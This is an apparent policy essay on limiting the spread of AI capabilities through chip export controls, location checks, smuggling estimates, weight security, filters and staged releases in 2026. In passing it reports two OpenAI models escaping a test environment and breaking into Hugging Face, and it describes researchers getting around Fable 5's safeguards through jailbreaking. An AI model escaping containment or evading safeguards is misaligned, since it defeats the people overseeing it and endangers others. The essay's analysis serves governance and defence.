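Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, offer some evidence from small models trained with up to 10¹⁹ operations. They combined public training methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times more efficient in six years, or only 1.9 times a year.

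That figure is probably too low for a serious follower because it covers only pretraining, the text-prediction stage. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and can make it much more capable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives the example of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which predicted text almost equally well after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

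The table applies each estimate to the $100 million capability and the $10,000 budget. The last column also accounts for cheaper chips by assuming that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, a figure Pilz and colleagues cite.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years, better methods only | Years, with cheaper chips too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, pretraining only (Patel and Han) | 1.9× | 14.6 | 9.4 |
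| Earlier standard estimate, 2012–2023 | 3× | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Models at the capability frontier (Ho and colleagues) | 6× | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Most efficient models (Ho and colleagues) | 9× | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Catch-up, low end (MIRI) | 16× | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Catch-up, high end (MIRI) | 60× | 2.2 | 2.1 |

The actual rate may well start near the bottom of the table and slow toward the top, because developers remove waste early and gains shrink at small scale. Even the slowest rate gives less than 15 years.

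### Frontier models below 10²⁶ operations

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published training figures that developers usually keep secret. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set capability records, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms and concludes that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do.

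A run of 10²⁶ operations still requires a large data center. It occupies about 29,000 chips for 100 days if each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. But many outsiders had assumed a larger run. If they overestimated by a factor of three, at k = 6 every date they calculated moves about seven months earlier.

As a result, rules that apply above a fixed amount of compute are already out of date. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some highly capable models. Since June the company has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year (k = 6), a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about 1.3 years of that decline.

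*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because unmonitored clusters might already be, or soon become, big enough to be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had described only most of its models, and that the strongest had probably used more compute. If so, how bad the news is would depend on how much compute the truly dangerous capabilities need.

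The compute needed also depends on who knows the methods. Anthropic's figure applies to its own training, and McCandlish believes that the company trains more efficiently than its competitors. A follower without Anthropic's methods would need more compute until the methods leaked or someone rediscovered them.

### How far behind the followers are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models, which anyone may download, lag behind proprietary ones. It takes each open-weight model's score on a common index and finds the first date on which a publicly available proprietary model had scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

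Several major open-weight models since 2024 have been roughly two to six months behind the frontier at launch, from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 175 for Ergo. Raschka's method counts only released models, so the gap to developers' in-house models is longer. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring models from different years with the same benchmarks, because every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made.

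An average can also hide the lag in the capability that matters. In hacking and other cyber skills, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that result in *The Epoch Brief* in October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, so the lag may have shortened since.

Anyone may download Ergo, but not everyone can run it. Its 1.1 trillion weights take up 550 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each, while a top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory. Consumer hardware therefore lags further behind. Toner roughly estimates that it often takes only a couple of years for a task that needed a world-class cluster to become possible on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip. Small businesses and universities fall in between, since they can buy or rent a server with several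 large chips.

These lags are much shorter than the five years in the worked example. The person with $10,000 would have to wait for training costs to fall only if every developer that reached the capability kept its weights secret. One open release or theft would shorten the wait to the time it takes to get suitable hardware.

### Leaders gain as well

Cheaper training also helps those who already have the most compute. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. If efficiency improves sixfold, a university with $1 million can train a model that used to cost $6 million, and a company with $1 billion can train one that would have cost $6 billion.

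Large investors at the frontier are the first to reach an imagined "Capability X". Companies with moderate budgets reach it after further gains in efficiency, and individuals or academics with very little compute reach it later still. By then, the large investors have moved on to something better. In practice the gap may widen, because the leaders have been increasing their spending faster than everyone else and can keep their best methods to themselves.

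A company with a stronger model, and enough chips to run many more copies than an attacker could, might find and repair the software flaws that a weaker model would exploit. This would weaken the first premise of Toner's argument, because a model that can break into today's power grids is much less dangerous once the operators have fixed the flaws it can exploit. Toner calls the time available for such repairs an adaptation buffer.

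But using more capable models for defense works better in some areas than others. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. The defender's model may also stop improving at the relevant task, which lets the followers catch up. Biology seems the harder case on both counts, since a defender who has designed a vaccine still has to manufacture it and get it into people. Defense can also be intrusive. Protecting people from manipulation by AI might mean monitoring their private messages.

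Some dangerous tools may need little compute even the first time they are trained. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. At the rate assumed above, a single data center chip could do that in three days. Pilz and colleagues expect similar biological design tools to matter for weapons. Monitoring large clusters would miss the first training run of such tools as well as the later copies.

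### Running thousands of copies

Some kinds of harm require many copies of a model working at once, so having the model is only part of having the capability. A model like Ergo uses about 55 billion of its weights for each token it produces, which takes about 1.1 × 10¹¹ operations. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second therefore needs about 5.5 × 10¹² operations a second. A thousand copies would need at least 14 data center chips, and a million would need at least 14,000. The actual numbers would be higher, because chips run models less efficiently than they train them.

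How much a shortage of chips protects against misuse depends on the threat. Guiding one novice through a laboratory procedure takes one copy of the model, so a shortage would hardly help. A campaign against every hospital in a country might take many thousands of copies, and whoever ran it would need a data center or a cloud account that somebody could notice.

This limit is also weakening. Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, October 8, 2026) reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology in history. According to the same issue, up to nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models.

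### What it would take to last for decades

A regime could try to slow the fall in costs by limiting chips. Researchers need chips for their experiments, so the limits should also slow the discovery of better methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this link for the length of tasks that AI can complete, and derive that growth in this length must be proportional to growth in compute. If the same held for the cost of a fixed capability, halving the growth rate of compute would reduce k from 6 to about 2.4 and double the wait from 5.1 years to 10.3.

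That is a substantial gain, but their model rules out AI research that speeds itself up without more compute. McCandlish thinks progress may accelerate as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much bigger. Radar Digital cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's pretraining has improved four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. But measures of what the models can do haven't sped up to match, and researchers don't agree on why.

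Keeping the $100 million capability out of reach of a $10,000 budget for 30 years requires k, the factor by which its cost falls each year, to stay below 1.36. Better chips alone push k above that. Even if all research on algorithms stopped tomorrow, the cost would reach $10,000 in about 27 years if the computation a dollar buys kept doubling every two years. Permanent denial would therefore mean holding back ordinary computer hardware as well as AI research, and bans on research bring intrusions of their own.

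The other option is to keep lowering the threshold. At k = 6, the run that occupies 29,000 chips today would need about 800 after two years and 22 after four. At k = 3, it would need about 3,200 after two years and 360 after four. Inspectors who began with a few hundred large data centers would have to add universities, mid-sized companies and eventually anyone with a rack of servers. If gains are smaller at small scale, that would delay this expansion more than prevent it.

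*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) recommended exempting small-scale computing from compute controls to protect privacy. The exemption barely weakens the controls as long as a dangerous capability needs thousands of chips. Once the capability needs only a few dozen, policymakers must either drop the exemption or stop trying to deny access to the capability.

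A regime that targets the frontier could watch the same small group of organizations for decades without becoming more intrusive, because the largest training runs stay large and few organizations can afford them. For a fixed capability, controls of similar intrusiveness can at most offer a delay, probably of several years if nobody releases or steals the weights and of months if somebody does.

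## Controlling chips at the point of sale and at the border

A delay of several years could be well worth having if it required little intrusion, and controlling trade is a promising way to get one. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that non-proliferation and inspection are separate, although the IAEA's example makes them look inseparable. In the regime they describe, the few countries that have a technology agree not to pass it on, but share some of its benefits with everyone else. These countries don't have to open their laboratories to one another.

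Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that controlling supply is less invasive because following goods between states intrudes less than watching what people do inside them, and because suppliers can act without the consent of those they refuse. They add that powerful states tend to like such regimes, which preserve their lead, and that cheating matters less, since the tenth country to get a weapon changes the balance of power far less than the first. Belfield proposes a version for chips, the Secure Chips Agreement, that would build on existing export controls.

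Both premises are largely true when the chips are sold, but they become less true as the chips travel onward and buyers who were refused look for other sources.

### Few factories, many chips

Several stages of the chip supply chain depend on very few companies. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that AI developers buy, and three firms make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that supplies those chips with data.

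Controls on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which make advanced chips, are among the least intrusive. ASML sells only dozens of these machines a year, each about the size of a bus, and its customers need its engineers to keep them running. A government can also block a sale without learning anything about the people who would have used the chips.

These controls also seem to work, at least for now. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Memory is the main bottleneck, and Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it uses only Chinese-made memory. After that, the main limit becomes the weaker performance of its chips, partly because Huawei can't use the densest manufacturing processes. Epoch AI expects Huawei to trail Nvidia by three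 to four years through 2030.

China has made more progress in replacing Nvidia at home than in catching up with it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips, but it also puts the Chinese lag at five to ten years. The delivery figure gives a different impression from Epoch AI's because it counts chips rather than the computing they can do.

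Even a factory has to know its customers. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, CSIS reports.

### Licenses, registers and signal delays

Finished chips are much harder to follow. Since 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has required licenses to export the most powerful ones to China and some other countries. The exporter states what it is selling, to whom and for what purpose, and the bureau approves or refuses the license. The bureau can learn a good deal about the buyer's plans from an honest application, but not what happens to the chips after delivery.

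Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a "dynamic ledger" of all the chips used in certain kinds of AI training, which could follow each chip from the factory to the data center. The manufacturer would give every chip a serial number, and each owner would report its sale. The same accounting method works for plutonium, which is tracked in kilograms.

A register that started today would miss every chip already sold. If the amount of compute sold keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI finds it has since 2024, those unregistered chips would make up about 40 percent of all compute after one year and 16 percent after two, ignoring chips that wear out. This falling share would help a regime that monitors frontier AI. It would help less with controlling a fixed capability, because the old chips would remain and reaching that capability would take fewer of them each year.

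A register also records only where a chip should be. To check where it is, a trusted server at a known place can send it a message and time the answer, which the chip signs with a secret key to prove its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × response time / 2

Suppose a server in Singapore contacts a chip that should be just across the border in Malaysia, and the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds. Light travels 1,200 km in that time, so the chip is at most 600 km away. It can't be in Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, because a reply from about 2,000 km away would take at least 13 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, since a busy network also causes delays. An owner can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer, unless someone extracts the chip's cryptographic key and puts it in another device.

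Verifying a chip's location is fairly cheap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites estimates that the software update would cost less than $1 million. The check would also need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. It doesn't expose the data on the chip or the chip's exact position.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, is more cautious. It concludes that location checks would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. A smuggled chip that never connects to the internet cannot respond to a check. A missing response might also mean that the chip has broken or that its owner runs it on an isolated network, and someone has to inspect it in person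 to find out. CSET therefore proposes combining location checks with physical inspections. It also wants a single body to know where every chip is meant to be, even after several resales.

| Control | What it reveals | To whom | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chipmaking machines | Who wants to build an advanced factory | Supplier governments | Who is really behind the factory's orders |
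| Export license | Buyer, quantity and stated purpose | Supplier governments | What happens after delivery |
| Register of owners | Who holds which chips, and where they should be | Whoever keeps the register | Whether the chips are there; older, unregistered chips |
| Signal delay | Which chip answered, and how far away it could be | Whoever runs the servers | Where a silent chip is; who uses an answering one |

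The last gap, remote access, is a serious one. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) distinguishes checking where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. A chip in Malaysia can pass every location check while a company in Beijing rents it over the internet. Customs officers have nothing to inspect because no goods cross a border. To stop such rentals, a government must have cloud companies identify their customers, which means monitoring what people do inside another state after all.

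### What has leaked

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". But on December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Estimates of smuggled compute use the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, as their unit. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the amount smuggled into China through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's compute. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these, so the low end is fairly solid, but the rest is an inference about undetected smuggling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of the country's total, 2.7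 and 2.8 million, the first of which includes computing that Chinese firms rent from Western clouds. The smuggled share would be nearer a quarter of either total.

Trade statistics also support this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A sixfold difference is hard to explain by bookkeeping, though countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

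By comparison, searching public records for individual chips turns up very little. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted chips in Chinese university contracts, worth $1.7 million, and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million. Together they are worth less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and it considers its totals almost certainly too low.

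Usually, a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. Larger firms may be involved too. Bloomberg and The New York Times reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. According to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026), US prosecutors unsealed an indictment on December 8 alleging that a Chinese executive working on Megaspeed's behalf had conspired to divert servers to China. A few days earlier, Huang had told the Senate that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips.

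Enforcement now extends well past the border, though it is still much less intrusive than resident inspectors. US authorities have hidden tracking devices in suspicious shipments, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. Nvidia now requires smaller cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

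### What a 1 percent leak could train

Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, called TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Together they have the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s. TPUs are probably harder to divert than Nvidia's chips because they mostly go to Google and a few large customers.

One percent of the supplier's output that quarter is 8,000 chips, or 20,000 H100-equivalents. If each H100-equivalent sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 145 days. According to the figures Jared Kaplan published in December, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that. Someone with comparable methods could therefore train a model of that class on those chips in under five months.

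The chips would have to end up in one place, with fast connections between them. If smugglers sold them in equal lots to 100 buyers, each would have 200 H100-equivalents, and the same training run would take about 40 years. But 200 would be plenty to run a model whose weights were already public or stolen. Those 200 could run more than 14,000 copies of a model like Amazon's Ergo at once, at the ideal rate.

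The next table shows how large a leak would let one buyer train the 10²⁶-operation model in 100 days. It assumes that each year the compute needed falls sixfold and the supplier's output grows 2.5-fold, in line with the market.

| | H100-equivalents needed | Shipped in one quarter | Largest tolerable leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 29,000 | 2 million | 1.45% |
| In one year | 4,800 | 5 million | 0.1% |
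| In two years | 800 | 12.5 million | 0.006% |

The leakage that controls can tolerate shrinks by a factor of 15 each year, or by a factor of 7.5 if the compute needed falls only threefold a year. Few customs services could claim to catch 99.9 percent of any smuggled good, let alone 99.99 percent.

Actual leakage is already above all three figures. Epoch AI's data imply that chip companies had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the spring of 2026, so the median smuggling estimate is about 3 percent of the world's supply. The controls still help, because China would surely have far more compute without them, and a shortage of chips limits how many large models its companies can train and how many users they can serve. But the controls can't keep China from reaching a fixed capability that needs tens of thousands of chips, and in a few years they won't keep much smaller buyers from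 reaching it either.

### Why a tracker weighs more on a state than on an owner

A location check imposes little on a Malaysian cloud company, because it gives the server's operator roughly the same information the company already gave the exporter.

A rival government has more to lose than any single chip owner. Suppose that Chinese companies legally buy 300,000 American chips, and that each chip responds once a day to servers run by a firm that Washington has approved. Each response reveals almost nothing by itself, but together they give a rough, constantly updated map of much of the country's computing. If 5,000 chips in one region stopped responding in the same week, an intelligence analyst might guess that the army had moved them to a closed network. Coe and Vaynman's security requirement, the point at which openness helps an attacker too much, applies to this combined information.

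The state also can't be sure that the software does nothing else. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* raised the possibility in 2024 that regulators might one day remotely lock or slow down chips found in restricted places. Supporters of the Chip Security Act, the American bill that would require tracking, say that it forbids such features. But the text quoted in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says only that nobody may read the act "as requiring" a kill switch, which leaves a manufacturer free to add one.

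Some evidence suggests that Beijing worries about this. In 2025, after the bill's introduction, Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and the company replied publicly that they contained no kill switches or backdoors. But in a July 2026 statement quoted in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026), the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to the chip bills on general grounds, such as "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains, and didn't single out tracking.

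To catch chips leaving Malaysia, Washington needs only the cooperation of Nvidia and its customers, so Beijing's objections matter much less now than they would in a joint regime that counted chips inside China. CSET suggests that a third party certified by the US Commerce Department should run the servers. This would avoid a conflict of interest for Nvidia but do little to reassure the Chinese army. An international operator might do better if both sides trusted its staff.

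### Acting without the buyer's consent

The second premise is literally true, because Washington restricted chip sales to China without asking China. But Washington still needs cooperation from American companies, its allies and the countries where smugglers relabel chips, and it has to keep wanting the restrictions.

American policy on chip exports has already reversed more than once. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its Blackwell line, and Washington still approves such sales case by case. Congress is now moving the other way. On December 8, 2026 House Republicans released a defense bill that would ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months, require businesses to track their chips and require licenses for remote access (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).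 It includes the MATCH Act, which would push allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment. The House could vote within days, but an 18-month ban is far shorter than a regime meant to last decades would need.

How chips would be tracked is still undecided. A House committee's March version of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose among methods that include signal checks and periodic audits, and would give it a year to impose them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners could move incriminating chips before an audit they expected, a problem that nuclear inspectors address with short-notice visits. The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff privately told him that the company could do the tracking,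 according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

Export controls don't require the consent of the buyers who are refused, but China has responded by spending heavily on its own chips. Beijing has also restricted which institutions may order the H200, partly to protect demand for domestic chips. Every year of controls gives Chinese chipmakers a more secure home market. If they eventually make enough good chips to export, the suppliers' agreement will have to include China too.

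### From CoCom to Wassenaar

Governments have tried to control sensitive exports together since the start of the Cold War. In 1949 the United States and its allies formed the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. Each member could veto another member's sale of a restricted item.

CoCom closed in 1994, a few years after the threat that had united its members disappeared. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its 42 members agree on lists and exchange information, but each decides for itself what to sell. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that Wassenaar is generally regarded as very successful, but also use it as their example of how such regimes weaken. Exporters want to sell, excluded buyers protest, and both push harder against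 the controls when the danger seems remote, which may be because the regime is working.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, illustrates the worry that powerful states make exceptions for friends. It requires most customers to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, but in 2008, at the United States' urging, it exempted India. The Missile Technology Control Regime, founded in 1987, couldn't control North Korea, which developed missiles from Soviet designs and sold them to countries that the regime's members had refused.

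Much of this carries over to chips. A small group of suppliers can cause significant delays, and advanced chips have unusually few suppliers. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could impose most of the necessary controls. They will face the same pressure to sell and to make exceptions for friendly countries, probably more of it, because the chip market is so large. A supplier outside the group would do the same damage as North Korea did, and China is much better placed to become one. Wassenaar is a poor forum for fixing this because it works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block decisions.

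CoCom restricted exports for four decades, but its task was easier than controlling AI chips. The Soviet bloc traded little with the West, whereas China is one of the chip industry's largest markets. CoCom also aimed only to keep an opponent behind a moving frontier, so a machine tool became less of a threat as it aged, whereas chips that are ten years out of date may be enough to reach a fixed AI capability.

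Nuclear suppliers had another advantage over chip exporters. They could sell a reactor with some confidence because the IAEA would check the fuel for as long as the reactor ran. Chip exporters could get similar assurance by making inspection a condition of sale, but export controls are attractive because they intrude little, and inspection would remove much of that benefit.

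## Restricting access to trained models

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers and sells only its outputs can cut off a customer at any moment, whereas a chip exporter has little control over a chip after delivery. Developers can keep a dangerous model's capability from spreading by protecting the weights from theft, offering the model only as a remote service, releasing it to selected users first, and training it to refuse dangerous requests. These measures require somebody to watch the company's staff, its business customers or the general public, but they do not require an international inspector.

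### Guarding the weights

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, made the non-proliferation proposal that Toner criticized. They would protect research ideas as well as weights.

AI developers would give access to model weights only to employees who need it, use several layers of defense in case one fails, and run programs to detect insiders who might steal or leak the weights. An employee might do so under pressure from a foreign government, perhaps while visiting their home country, or because they believe everyone should have the technology. Governments would require test break-ins and share intelligence about hackers, as well as information about employees whom AI developers had fired as serious security risks. They would also let companies vet job applicants more thoroughly than the law now allows.

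The developers' staff bear nearly all of this intrusion. They are few compared with the customers and can choose to work elsewhere, though someone wrongly listed as a risk might struggle to find another job in the industry. Some protections, such as limiting the bandwidth out of the machines that store the weights, intrude on nobody. A thief could copy 200 gigabytes of weights in about 27 minutes over a line that carries 1 gigabit per second. If the only line out carries 10 megabits per second, the same theft takes about 44 hours, long enough that somebody might notice it.

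Hendrycks and colleagues aim to keep out well-funded terrorists and ideological insiders, but don't expect to keep out the most capable states. Keeping those states out could take years. They report that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and that many other researchers would have trouble getting a security clearance. The rest would have to move to an isolated site. They consider this approach self-destructive, and think publicly releasing a model may be a far greater threat than theft by a superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to make a biological weapon.

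A model stolen by a state may not stay with that state. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so a stolen capability could become public a few months later. Security that stops terrorists but not states will contain a given level of capability only if the states able to steal it keep it secret.

Companies now have to protect their weights from theft by AI models as well as by people. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

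### Filters that read every request

Keeping the weights secret doesn't stop customers from using the model for harm, so developers add safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering both requests and answers, and adding "circuit breakers" that interrupt the model when its internal activity suggests work on weapons. They also recommend checking who customers are and monitoring what they do.

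Filters and identity checks work much better together. Suppose the filters stop 99.9 percent of an attacker's attempts, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the company closes an account after ten blocked attempts, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 1 percent per account, and making 1,000 attempts takes about 100 accounts. Opening that many is easy if each requires only an email address, but identity verification makes it much harder.

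Identity checks also let a company relax its filters for people with a good reason to ask, such as a virologist who can prove where they work. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that the government test these safeguards before a model is released, since much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified. They prefer liability to licensing, because best practice changes every year and few agencies could keep up. A developer would be presumed partly responsible if someone used its model to cause mass harm.

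Such safeguards also affect ordinary users, as with Anthropic's Fable 5. The company released Fable on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only trusted partners received Mythos, for cyber defense. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), small AI systems called classifiers check each exchange with Fable for signs of hacking. Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards.

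Bypassing the safeguards is called jailbreaking, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of forbidden behavior. Nobody had found one for Fable by the end of June, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says someone probably will. Filters therefore delay misuse, and the developer has to keep repairing them for as long as it offers the model.

### A head start for selected users

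A staged release gives defenders a strong model before attackers can get it. The Information reports that Anthropic shared Mythos, a model with powerful hacking capabilities, with selected partners in April 2026. About two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards.

Google similarly released Gemini 4 Carbon only to vetted cyber defenders on October 28, according to *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026). Google planned to widen access step by step through its Fairwind Program, which has more than 650 partners, including governments, large technology platforms and operators of hospitals, banks and power grids. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the conditions for access: a background check, a phishing-resistant login, a log of how the model is used, and no sharing of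 access. Only a partner's own security teams may use the model.

These conditions apply to a fairly small number of professionals, who get something valuable in return, much as non-nuclear states get civilian technology under the NPT. But the advantage was brief, because Google opened Carbon to everyone on November 10, 13 days after the first release (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

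Thirteen days is enough time to find and repair some software flaws, but far too little to develop a vaccine. Open-weight models trailed in cyber skills by six to seven months, so most of the delay before a hacking capability becomes freely available comes from the time other developers need to catch up, and staged release adds very little to it.

### Nineteen days without Fable

On June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make the model identify software flaws.

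On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 after being unavailable for 19 days.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests. The suspension probably didn't keep the disputed ability from anyone, because weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also says US government testers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The order may still have prevented other misuse, if attackers would have found a more serious jailbreak in those 19 days.

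The episode also showed that a government can cut off users around the world from a model with one letter, without inspecting any buildings. This was possible only because the weights were on servers Anthropic controlled. Applying the order as written would have been much more intrusive for customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. For a service open to the public, this could mean asking every customer for proof of citizenship.

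### Voluntary review and licensing in practice

Ten days before the Fable order, President Trump signed an executive order on access to new models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under this order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers may voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. This limited release may itself come before a public one. The order says that it doesn't authorize any mandatory licensing.

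This review intrudes mainly on developers. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expects participating developers to face probing questions about their models' design, training data and test results. It also warns that storing these details in federal systems could attract hackers, and that the review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

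In late June the government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time Washington had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied and on June 26 released the model to about 20 government-approved companies. The administration cleared a broad launch by July 8. DW reports that OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

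Conner (2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, and argues this more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. No single step amounts to licensing, but together the steps let the government set the standard for a model, choose who gets it early and decide when the public may have it. After what happened to Anthropic, other developers could hardly treat a request as optional. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June.

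That seems a fair description of the effect, although it rests on two cases that each lasted less than three weeks. The legal basis is weaker. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system unless Congress had authorized it. Anthropic and OpenAI both complied, so these cases didn't test that argument.

| Restriction in 2026 | Who had to wait | How long | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
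| Mythos, limited release in April | Everyone except selected partners | About two months, until Fable 5 | Head start for defenders |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | All customers | 19 days for Fable | Stronger filter, more harmless requests blocked |
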